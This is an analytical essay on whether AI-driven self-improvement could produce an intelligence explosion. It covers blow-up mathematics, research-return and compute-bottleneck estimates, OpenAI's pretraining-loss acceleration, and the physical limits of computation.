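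A minimum delay rules out infinity only if it applies to every loop that could reach infinity by itself. *Stochastic Delay Differential Equations have blow-up solutions* (Busse, 2024) summarises a result by Ishiwata and Nakata about growth that depends on both its present level and its level a fixed time ago. Under a technical condition, such growth can reach infinity only if it could still do so with the delayed input held constant. So a three-month minimum for training wouldn't rule out infinity if a faster loop could reach it without new training.

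An average delay isn't enough either. Ichida studied growth that depends on a fading memory of all past levels, and found that it can still become infinite in finite time, because some of the memory is always very recent. The delay must have a strict minimum. In one sense it certainly does, since even a turn that consists entirely of calculation takes time on any physical machine. The practical question is whether that minimum is closer to a microsecond or a month.

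### Solomonoff's shrinking doublings

The best-known example of shrinking generation times goes back to Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematical theory of learning. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) quotes its popular version from a 1996 text by Yudkowsky, which starts from the observation that computing speed doubles every two years. Suppose that AI systems on these computers take over the research that makes computers faster. The first doubling takes 24 months. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the same amount of work takes them 12 months, then 6, then 3. The series 24 + 12 + 6 + 3 + … adds up to 48 months, after which computing speed would be infinite.

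Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, took a halving of computing costs every four years as the normal pace, and assumed that the pace was proportional to the size of the computer science community, including its machines. The more money people spent on AI researchers, the sooner his equations reached infinity. In the three cases he worked out, this took about 5, 11 and just over 21 years. He didn't take these dates literally. He wrote that infinities in science usually show that the equations are breaking down, and that the weakest part of his own was the assumption that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper. That had required one new technology after another, and for those not yet discovered "we only have a faith based on performance of the past". He claimed only that the scientific community, machines included, could grow at least 100-fold within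 11 years.

The simple version becomes more realistic with a minimum doubling time and a ceiling. Suppose that no doubling can take less than one month, and that computing power can rise by at most 13 orders of magnitude, a figure that comes from the physical limits on computation, discussed later. Thirteen orders of magnitude is about 43 doublings. The first five take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, or 46.5 months in total. The sixth would take three weeks, but the minimum makes it a month, and the same goes for the remaining 37. The whole climb takes 84.5 months, or about seven years. Other minimum times give very different totals:

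| Shortest possible doubling | Time for 43 doublings |
|---|---|
| No minimum | 4 years |
| 1 month | 7 years |
| 3 months | 13.5 years |
| 6 months | 23.5 years |
| 1 year | 44 years |

Even without the infinity, growth in the example is still very fast. With a one-month minimum, computing power grows about 275-billion-fold in the last 38 months. The minimum time matters more than the ceiling, since lowering the ceiling from 13 orders of magnitude to 10 would shorten the climb by only ten months in that case. The three-month row uses about the time that Davidson and colleagues give for training a leading model. Each turn could also more than double computing power. If each turn brought a tenfold gain, 13 three-month turns would complete the climb in just over three years.

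Moravec showed that the argument doesn't need exponential progress. If the second generation of machines is twice as fast as the first, the third three times as fast and so on, the generations take 24, 12, 8, 6, ... months, and the total is infinite. If speed instead rises with the square of the generation number, they take 24, 6, 2.7, 1.5, ... months, and the total is about 39.5 months. Speed has to grow only slightly faster than in the first case for the total to be finite.

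*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) reaches a similar result with a model in which computers produce knowledge and knowledge improves computers. If the world's computing power is proportional to its knowledge, growth is only exponential. But if knowledge makes computers both faster and more numerous, so that computing power is proportional to the square of knowledge, growth becomes infinite in finite time. Both results weaken the objection that exponential improvement in hardware can't last, because much slower improvement would be enough, but they don't weaken the objection that generation times must have a minimum.

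### When the infinity comes from the measure

A quantity can also go to infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Suppose that an AI system succeeds at 90 per cent of its tasks and gains one percentage point each year. At first, it fails once in every 10 tasks on average. After five years it fails once in 20, after nine years once in 100, and after ten years it never fails. Its success rate has risen in a straight line from 90 to 100 per cent. But if capability is measured by the average number of tasks per failure, it has become infinite in ten years, along the same kind of curve that the power law produces when *r* is 2.

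Ord compares such cases to a coordinate singularity, an infinity that disappears when one measures the same thing differently. The first mathematical description of a black hole had an infinity at its outer boundary, and physicists took decades to establish that the infinity came from the choice of coordinates.

This affects a widely used measure of AI progress, METR's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a skilled person. If a model became perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work that METR tests, its time horizon would be infinite. Yet it might still learn slowly from new experience or lack creativity, and another model might solve much harder problems with less computing. So a forecast that the time horizon will go to infinity isn't absurd, but it isn't a forecast of infinite intelligence. An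 infinite time horizon also wouldn't drive the loop described above, because the loop needs AI to work faster and the time horizon measures task length, not speed.

Some changes of measure don't affect whether progress is heading for infinity. If capability goes to infinity, so does its logarithm, on the same date. So people who disagree about whether to rate chess programs by their odds of winning or by Elo points can still agree about whether progress is heading for infinity, even if they can't agree about whether it is exponential.

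If a measure of ability has a maximum, rescaling it can make steady progress look like a singularity. Hutter, an AI researcher, also uses chess as an example. A perfect strategy exists and can be given a score of 1. If a program's score at time *t* equals *t*, the program becomes perfect at time 1 without any explosion. Someone who measured the same program by 1/(1 − score) would see a mathematical singularity at that time. Hutter thinks the first scale is more sensible, because a program with a score of 0.501 is only slightly better than one with 0.5.

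Hutter suspects that general intelligence may be like chess in this respect. He defines it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and he and Shane Legg turned that definition into a score between 0 and 1. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no real computer can run, gets the top score. On this definition intelligence can't be infinite, though an agent could keep approaching the maximum forever. Hutter doubts that humans are near the top but can't rule it out, and he notes that a tiny advantage near the maximum might still decide who wins, as split seconds do in sport.

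### Faster thinking and better thinking

In Solomonoff's series, computers get faster, which isn't the same as getting more intelligent. Hutter calls a rapid rise in computing resources a "speed explosion" and reserves "intelligence explosion" for a rapid rise in intelligence far beyond the human level.

He separates the two with a thought experiment about a simulated world whose inhabitants are software copies of people. If the computers running it become faster and everything in the simulation speeds up equally, the inhabitants notice only that the world outside seems to slow down. If the speed became infinite at a finite date, they would live through an endless future before that date without becoming any cleverer. People outside would see activity too fast to follow, which might eventually look like noise.

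The result is different if the agent speeds up but its surroundings don't. It then has more time to think about each observation and should make better decisions, up to the limit of what it can work out from the information it has. AIs that do research are in this position, because experiments and training runs don't speed up with their thoughts. So a speed explosion would certainly produce more research per month and would probably improve its quality somewhat, but it might not produce discoveries that need a better kind of mind.

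Hutter also thought it implausible that intelligence could explode with a fixed amount of computing, even if algorithms improved. He gave little argument for this. His claim would rule out the software-only explosion that Davidson and colleagues consider most likely to come first. Software progress since 2012 is some evidence against him, because it lets a fixed stock of chips support increasingly capable systems, although it doesn't show how long this can continue.

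### Where an explosion would stop

If growth can't reach infinity, it must slow down at some point, and Ord lists several ceilings that could slow it. The highest is the limit of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and couldn't predict a chaotic system far ahead or win a game from a hopeless position. The next ceiling is the best intelligence possible with the available resources. The solar system has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars, and spreading to others would be slow.

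The remaining limits are lower. Silicon chips may reach their best possible form while still far short of what physics allows, and the same could happen to neural networks as a way of using those chips. Training data might lack whole areas of knowledge, especially skills that people can't put into words. The process might stall even earlier because of some weakness in the AI system that started it.

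Growth stops at the lowest ceiling that the systems can't find a way past, so two explosions that started from different methods could end at very different levels. Writers who expect an intelligence explosion to produce a perfectly rational being assume, often without saying so, that it will get past all the lower ceilings. A ceiling that is low by cosmic standards might still be far above any human. Hutter also expects physics to prevent a true infinity, but he thinks today's computers are so far from the physical limits that reaching them would be a reasonable approximation to infinity.

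A minimum generation time works differently from a ceiling, because it limits the pace and leaves the level open. What happens at the minimum depends on the gain per turn. If each turn adds a fixed amount, growth becomes linear. If each turn adds a fixed percentage, growth becomes exponential. Ord finds the second case quite plausible, and expects that an explosion would then go through these phases:

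1. Human researchers drive progress, which is exponential at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the generation time falls. The percentage growth rate keeps rising, so growth is super-exponential.
3. The generation time reaches its minimum. Growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling, and the curve levels off.

The example with a one-month minimum follows the last three phases, though its growth stops abruptly at the ceiling. The doublings get shorter for nearly four years, then come monthly for just over three. In this picture, the equations that lead to infinity describe only the second phase well.

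The order of the phases isn't certain. Capability could hit a ceiling before the generation time stopped falling, leaving no steady exponential phase. The gains per turn could also keep growing after the generation time had reached its minimum, keeping growth super-exponential. Progress could also become dangerously fast without an explosion. If AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace.

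### What measurements can't settle

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) apply Osgood's test to AI in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*. They suggest that companies use benchmark scores and their own power and data use to estimate how the speed of improvement changes with capability. If the speed grows more than proportionally with capability, they write, "runaway can happen; if not, it cannot".

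Ord's analysis shows why this claim is too strong. The test depends on *f*(*A*) at every level up to infinity, but measurements cover only the levels systems have already reached. A system could improve with *r* = 2 for a thousandfold rise in capability, then drop to *r* = 0.5 and never reach infinity. Another could improve slowly with *r* below 1 for decades and then accelerate. The measured slope is conclusive only if one already knows that the same power law holds at every level.

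Another problem is that the measure Jafari and colleagues recommend records how far a system's errors have fallen towards the minimum possible for any system, so it has a maximum and can't become infinite. Their approach is stronger when it uses physical limits. If electricity, cooling and memory put a firm upper bound on the speed of improvement at every level, that bound can rule out infinity without a forecast of what researchers will discover.

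Rising growth rates don't prove that capability will reach infinity either. Suppose capability grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. If the pattern continued for a year, capability would rise about 310-fold. Yet it would still be finite at every date, because its growth rate rises by only a fixed amount each month.

Small measurement errors also matter. In the power-law table above, capability after nine years is 2.46 times its starting level when *r* is 1 and 2.57 times when *r* is 1.1. No existing measure of AI capability could reliably distinguish these, though only the curve for *r* = 1.1 becomes infinite, after a century.

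Ord still counts an elasticity above 1 as some evidence for explosive growth, and one below 1 as some evidence against it. He would also measure how the elasticity is changing, and how quickly and how far the generation time can fall. He suggests that governments might require leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the reinforcement learning that follows it. Doubling times are not a substitute, because they can shrink while the generation time stays the same. In the earlier example, each turn takes a year, but the fifth turn raises capability from 1,806 to more than 3 million, which is a doubling about every 34 days.

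## Whether self-improvement would speed up or fade out

Today's measurements are relevant to AI progress over the next few years, but they can't show whether it could reach infinity. Better AI speeds up AI research, but each discovery leaves harder problems to solve. Progress accelerates if the first effect outweighs the second, and otherwise fades. To judge which effect is stronger, sceptics and believers mostly use the same equation, which the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe growth in whole economies.

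### Ideas get harder to find

In Jones's model, used earlier to discuss the power law, progress is proportional to *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β), where *L* is research effort and *A* is the current level of technology. The percentage growth rate is therefore proportional to *L*^λ/*A*^β. As technology advances, *A*^β rises, so a fixed number of researchers produces ever slower percentage growth. Steady growth requires research effort to rise exponentially. Economists have found this pattern in fields from farming to semiconductors, including the Moore's law figures that Thorstad relies on. Cunningham and colleagues report the same result from studies of AI software, where progress would not accelerate by itself without some further feedback.

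Some evidence now suggests that AI agents face the same problem. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. From interviews with people who work on NanoGPT, METR estimated that human labour costs about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but their performance roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. The agents' result comes from a single run, so it's weak evidence about what they could do with a different approach.

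Much past progress also came from improvements that may be hard to repeat. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of each year's public training data and public model design. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better designs made it only 3.7 times as efficient. This result may not hold for the largest models, since Patel and Han used very little computing by the standards of leading laboratories. Cunningham and colleagues think developers can benefit only once from filtering text more carefully. They are more hopeful about the practice tasks used later in training, which AI systems could help to design.

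*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas. According to this summary, AI progress has sped up, but each unit of it has required more research spending than the last. Garicano and Imas conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

The technologist Ramez Naam combines these points in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026). He argues that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, and that laboratories may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. If he is right, AI could take over a large share of the work without progress speeding up, because its help would only offset the growing difficulty of the problems. Of the arguments against an intelligence explosion, this seems to me the hardest to rebut by citing how much code AI writes.

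### When AI supplies the researchers

Jones's model has one feedback, in which the level of technology affects how hard the next advance is. Once AI can do the research, there is a second feedback, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. The percentage growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(λ − β), so it rises as *A* grows if λ is greater than β.

The return to research, λ/β, is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. Acceleration requires a return above 1. Researchers can estimate it from the years when people did all the work. In Jones's model, the steady growth rate of efficiency equals the growth rate of research effort multiplied by this return. For example, if effort and efficiency both triple every year, the return is 1.

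If the return is close to 1, the growth rate changes only gradually as software improves. Suppose λ is 0.6. If β is 0.5, the return is 1.2, and software has to become about 1,000 times as efficient before its growth rate doubles. If β is 0.75, the return is 0.8, and the growth rate falls to about a third of its initial value by the time software is 1,000 times as efficient.

Automation could also cause a jump in speed whether or not the return is above this threshold. If AI suddenly multiplied research effort by ten, progress would become about four times as fast with λ at 0.6, even if the speedup later faded. A laboratory could therefore have a year or two of startlingly fast progress with a return below 1, and outsiders could easily mistake this for the start of an explosion.

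In Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson concluded from the historical record that the return to software research could well be above 1. If so, AI systems able to do all AI research could set off accelerating progress without additional chips. This is compatible with the finding that human research alone fades, because AI researchers would add the second feedback, which is absent from the historical data.

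The uncertainty is large, though. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) describes other estimates of the same threshold as imperfect and mixed. Another problem is that software improved while computing power was growing very fast. Research by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, found that pretraining efficiency improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some of the best ideas may therefore help only when developers also have more chips. With a fixed stock of chips, progress could then fade even if the historical return was above 1.

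Cunningham and colleagues reply that researchers may have developed methods for large models because they expected to have more and more computing power. If the supply were fixed, people or AI systems might look for methods that make better use of smaller training runs. This is reasonable, but nobody at a leading laboratory has had to try it yet.

Eth and Davidson also consider the objection that every improvement has to wait months while developers train a new model from scratch. They think developers can get around this by using part of each efficiency gain to shorten training, and by making improvements that don't need a full training run, such as those to harnesses and fine-tuning. If training takes three months and its efficiency quadruples, a developer can train the next model with twice as much effective compute in six weeks. After five such rounds, training would take about three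 days.

In this example, half of the doublings in efficiency go into shortening training and only half into making the model more capable, so the return to research has to be higher than the simple threshold suggests for progress to speed up. Ord showed that a minimum training time would also rule out infinite progress in a finite time, but progress could still speed up a great deal before training reached that minimum.

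### Whether computing power is the bottleneck

Researchers also need chips for their experiments. If AI gave a laboratory a thousand times as much thinking but no more chips, its new AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results. Or they might use the extra thinking to design better experiments and run fewer of them.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. It is above 1 for inputs that replace each other easily, called substitutes, and below 1 for inputs that people need together, called complements. In the invented example below, computing power and thinking start out equally important, and only the amount of thinking increases.

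| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 10 times the thinking | Research effort with 1,000 times the thinking | Highest possible research effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | no limit |

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this elasticity from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, one per laboratory for each year with available data. A company that wants to keep its costs down will shift towards whichever input becomes cheaper, and the size of the shift shows how easily one input replaces the other.

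They first compared researchers' pay with the price of a calculation. Calculations became much cheaper over the decade, and the laboratories increased their computing power per employee even faster than prices fell. This gives an elasticity of 2.58, so computing power and thinking look like good substitutes.

They then supposed that the important input is the number of experiments close in size to a leading model. Leading models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive, even relative to salaries, although individual calculations became cheaper. Yet companies spent a growing share of their budgets on experiments rather than staff, so staff probably can't replace them. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

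The same facts therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether researchers need calculations or near-full-size experiments. With an elasticity of 2.58, limited computing power doesn't prevent an explosion, and the outcome depends on the return to research. With an elasticity near zero, extra thinking achieves almost nothing without extra experiments, so an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as the field advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion on their own.

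I think the second version is closer to how laboratories describe their work, since ideas that succeed on a small scale often fail on a large one. Whitfill and Wu add a statistical argument for it. Taking the size of training runs into account changed the first version's result, which shouldn't have happened if that version were right.

However, the data behind the second version are very poor. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every laboratory used a third as much for research as for training, a ratio they took from a single press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-full-size experiments constant, and they warn that the result could be "badly wrong". Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI, which suggests that final training runs took only a tenth of OpenAI's research and development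 computing in 2024 and experiments took the rest.

A laboratory could also ease the bottleneck by learning more from small experiments. If researchers could reliably predict a full-size model's results from a model a thousandth of the size, they could run a thousand times as many useful tests. A single gain of this kind wouldn't change the conditions for an explosion, but AI that kept getting better at such predictions might.

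The supply of chips does not have to stay fixed either. More capable AI brings in more revenue, which pays for the chips and data used to make the next models more capable. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic feedback can produce acceleration even if the software feedback is too weak to do so alone. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but outside investors still fund much of their spending. The economic feedback therefore depends partly on what investors expect AI to earn, and it could weaken suddenly if they lost confidence.

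### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues combine these effects in one condition. Acceleration sustains itself if

(return to research) × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of software efficiency on AI capability) > 1

They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score.

They use 1 for the return to research, because software efficiency, research staff and the supply of chips have all been growing roughly threefold a year. They use 6.5 for the effect of efficiency on capability, which means that doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. The effect of capability on research effort therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional point has to raise research effort by about 15 per cent. At that rate, doubling software efficiency roughly doubles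 research effort, which is just enough to overcome the growing difficulty of the research.

They estimate the actual effect at 9 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 along with its first coding agent. Studies at that time didn't clearly show that AI sped up engineering. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported producing about four times as much with AI. A fourfold rise over 16 points is 9 per cent a point. Research effort would have had to rise about tenfold over the same 16 points to reach the threshold.

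Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback was too weak for self-sustaining acceleration over that period but is probably getting stronger. For example, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a note on the paper, two of its contributors at METR call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

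Naam uses the same model and finds a much larger gap. He writes that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, whereas going from 9 to 15 per cent takes less than a doubling. The disagreement is over how much a more capable AI adds to research as a whole. The table shows how much this changes the answer if the other two numbers stay at 1 and 6.5.

| Assumption about AI's effect on research | Rise in research effort per ECI point | Strength of the feedback (1 sustains acceleration) | How many times stronger it must be |
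|---|---|---|---|
| Staff produce 4 times as much, and so does research as a whole | 9% | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| Staff produce 4 times as much, but account for a third of research effort | 2.9% | 0.19 | 5 |
| Staff produce twice as much, and account for a third of research effort | 1.5% | 0.09 | 11 |
| Running AI researchers takes a tenth of research spending | 1.5–3% | 0.10–0.20 | 5–10 |

In the top row, a fourfold gain for staff counts as a fourfold gain for research, although chips and experiments also limit what a laboratory can do. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this overstates the effect, and they think the fourfold figure itself is very likely too high. In METR's survey, technical workers reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models in one earlier estimate, and with that share the gap is already about fivefold.

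The bottom row uses another method from the same paper. It multiplies the share of research spending used to run AI researchers by a number between 0.15 and 0.3, which reflects how much a more capable AI researcher is worth compared with more copies of the old one. The table's share of one tenth is only an illustration, because no laboratory has published its share. But it reproduces Naam's range, so the model is as consistent with a gap of 5 to 10 times as with a gap of less than two. On these figures, acceleration would sustain itself only if running AI researchers took between half and all of research spending.

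Naam's larger gap looks more realistic to me for the period before mid-2026, since a productivity gain for staff is not the same as one for the laboratory. But the gap's size is a poor guide to how long it will last. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. That share may have started very small, but a calculation based on it could be out of date within a year.

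The return to research is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of growth in software efficiency that go as high as tenfold a year. If that estimate is right and research effort has grown threefold a year, the return is about 2.1 instead of 1. The threshold then falls to about 7 per cent per point, which is below their own estimate of 9 per cent. If efficiency has grown only 2.5-fold a year, the threshold rises to about 18 per cent. Any single figure for the gap therefore depends on which of several badly measured numbers are used, and I wouldn't put much weight on whether the result falls just above or just below 1.

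### The break in OpenAI's training record

Part of Naam's case in September was that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. Two months later, OpenAI published data that seem to show it accelerating.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, released the company's record of pretraining loss. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word or piece of a word. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is low if the model gives a high probability to the text that actually follows. Pachocki argues that it tracks the underlying intelligence that later stages of training put to use.

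According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss on OpenAI's test text was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the published figures for all 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

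This answers one of Naam's arguments but not his main one. Progress has sped up sharply on at least one important measure while AI was taking over more of the research. But the strength of the feedback depends on how much of the improvement AI caused, and a curve of loss over time can't show that.

Sevenfold faster progress in loss also doesn't mean sevenfold faster progress in capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and receive rewards. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the difference coming from reinforcement learning.

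Progress on loss and progress on capability indices have sped up at different times. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 per cent acceleration in the best ECI scores to April 2024, when reasoning models were about to appear and OpenAI's pretraining was making little progress. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* reports the reverse in 2026, when loss broke from its trend but two capability indices did not. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, such as long chains of reasoning. Until someone confirms this, the indices are a good reason to doubt that AI as a whole is improving several times faster.

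### Other explanations for the break

OpenAI may have been catching up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 on this measure, despite coming out nearly three years later, and that steady improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once, with plenty of spare computing power for larger training runs.

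The figures are compatible with this account. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the model at 0.76 in 2026, loss fell by about 0.15 in roughly three and a half years, or a little over 0.04 a year. A long pause followed by a quick recovery could have the same start and end points as steady progress at that rate, and it would produce a sharp break in the middle without any help from AI.

Some of the break could come from the measurement, as Ord has suggested. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI's test text is small. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into pieces between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which affects the loss per piece unless someone corrects for it. The test text comes from OpenAI's own code, and if AI wrote some of that code, newer models might predict it better for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. None of these problems obviously explains a break in February 2026,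 but they make the exact ratio of 7.1 less trustworthy.

The evidence from Anthropic is more direct, because METR tried to work out what caused the speed-up. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, which supports its estimate that most of the speed-up came from AI. But METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that now includes comments on METR's assessment, nostalgebraist (2024) suggests instead that Anthropic may have been getting the same benefit from reinforcement learning that OpenAI got a year earlier. OpenAI's capability scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and coding agents were then too weak to explain the change. Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. This interpretation fits the public scores well.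 Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* similarly found that two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, predicted three measures of progress better than any other curve it tried. That pattern looks more like a change of method than like feedback that keeps getting stronger, although AI's help could have become important after the change.

Believers can reply that the feedback has had little time to show up. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes, thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems within a few years. In both fields, AI can try ideas persistently and check the answers. Pachocki thinks a similar "avalanche" of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. I think the comparison holds for the parts of AI research with quick tests, such as making code run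 faster. It's less convincing for changes that only a full-size training run can confirm. Even on a problem with a clear score, the NanoGPT agents ran out of ideas.

### Data that would settle the matter

The most useful addition to OpenAI's record would be the amount of computing used to train each of the 13 models. Researchers could then separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods. If better methods account for most of the recent fall in loss, software efficiency has been growing much faster than threefold a year. If larger runs account for most of it, researchers can infer little about self-improvement from the break. Figures from other companies would also help. Kaplan has published Anthropic's loss curve, and figures from a company that never paused pretraining would be a good test of the catch-up explanation.

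The next year of data should also help show which explanation is right. If OpenAI was catching up, loss should fall more slowly once the company has used up the accumulated research and spare computing power. If AI is driving the improvement, loss should keep falling at the new pace or faster, even if the company's staff and computing power grow no faster than before.

Neither test measures the effect of AI capability on research effort, the number on which Naam differs most from Cunningham and colleagues. To measure it, Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories to publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. They also want to know what share of technical advances AI produced. A randomised trial in which some research teams get a more capable model than others would be better still. The trial would have to measure finished research, since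 a team can write far more code without making any more discoveries.

Another experiment would address the question that Whitfill and Wu couldn't answer. A laboratory could give teams randomly chosen amounts of research labour and computing power, and measure how much each adds to progress. This would be expensive with human researchers, but the laboratory could use AI researchers instead. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If they expect little from doubling the researchers alone, computing power is probably the bottleneck.

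## How much computation physics and mathematics allow

Self-improvement has to stop at some point, however fast it goes. Computers need energy and matter, and some problems take more steps than any machine could perform. Physicists can calculate some of these limits without knowing how future computers will work.

### The energy cost of erasing a bit

Heat is the physical limit that engineers are most likely to run into. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that a computer that erases one bit of information must normally release at least

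*E* = *kT* ln 2

of energy as heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule pays for roughly 3 × 10²⁰ erasures.

Erasing a bit usually produces heat because the basic laws of physics don't destroy information. Erasure turns two possible states, 0 and 1, into one, so the record of which it was has to go somewhere else. It usually ends up in the random motion of nearby molecules, which is heat. Ordinary computer logic often erases information. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three combinations. A NOT gate doesn't erase information, because it only swaps 0 and 1.

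In 2012, physicists first measured the minimum heat released by erasing a single bit. This minimum holds only for very slow erasure, and halving the erasure time doubles the extra heat. Cooling the computer doesn't help on Earth, because the refrigerator uses at least as much energy as the colder chip saves.

### Computing without erasing

A computer that erased nothing could in principle use less energy than Landauer's limit. In 1973, Charles Bennett showed how to rewrite any computation as a series of reversible steps. The computer keeps every intermediate result until it has the answer, copies the answer, and then runs backwards to return its working memory to the starting state without erasing it. According to Bennett's *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (2011), the reversible version need not take much more time or memory than the original.

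In most of the designs Bennett describes, the energy lost per step falls to zero only as the speed does. Others could run at a constant speed without losing energy, but only in complete isolation from heat and noise. A real machine would also make errors, and correcting them means erasing bits, which also uses energy.

Reversible chips are still at an early stage. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* describes Ice River, a test chip from the London company Vaire Computing that combines reversible logic with a power supply that recovers part of its energy. Ice River used about 30 per cent less energy than a regular chip on the same computation, a gain of less than a fifth of an order of magnitude. The method is slow, but such chips produce less heat, so engineers could pack them more densely.

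### How fast matter can compute

Energy also limits speed. To perform an operation, a computer has to move from one physical state to another that a measurement can reliably tell apart from it. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that this takes at least

*t* = *h*/4*E*

where *h* is Planck's constant (6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds) and *E* is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level. In quantum mechanics, a state is a combination of waves, each of which oscillates at a rate proportional to its energy. The new state is fully distinct from the old one only when the waves have shifted enough to cancel any overlap between the two, and with little energy they shift slowly.

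A system that switches back and forth between two states can reach this speed. A long computation, which passes through many different states, can go only half as fast, so each joule allows about 3 × 10³³ operations a second.

The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), applied the result to a one-kilogram computer. By Einstein's *E* = *mc*², a kilogram contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. Lloyd used the faster of the two rates and got 4*mc*²/*h*, or about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Dividing the work among more processors doesn't raise the total, because each processor has less energy and runs more slowly. Hans-Joachim Bremermann had earlier proposed a limit of *mc*²/*h*, about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second for each kilogram. Critics objected that he had misread the uncertainty principle, the quantum rule he relied on, but his figure is within a factor of four of Lloyd's.

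No one is likely to build a machine that comes near either figure. To use all its energy for computing, Lloyd's "ultimate laptop" would have to turn its mass into radiation and particles at about a billion degrees and control them. Even if it made fewer than one error in 10¹⁰ operations, removing the errors would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's output. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* derives lower limits for such a machine, about a thousand times lower for parallel work and a billion times lower for work done one step at a time.

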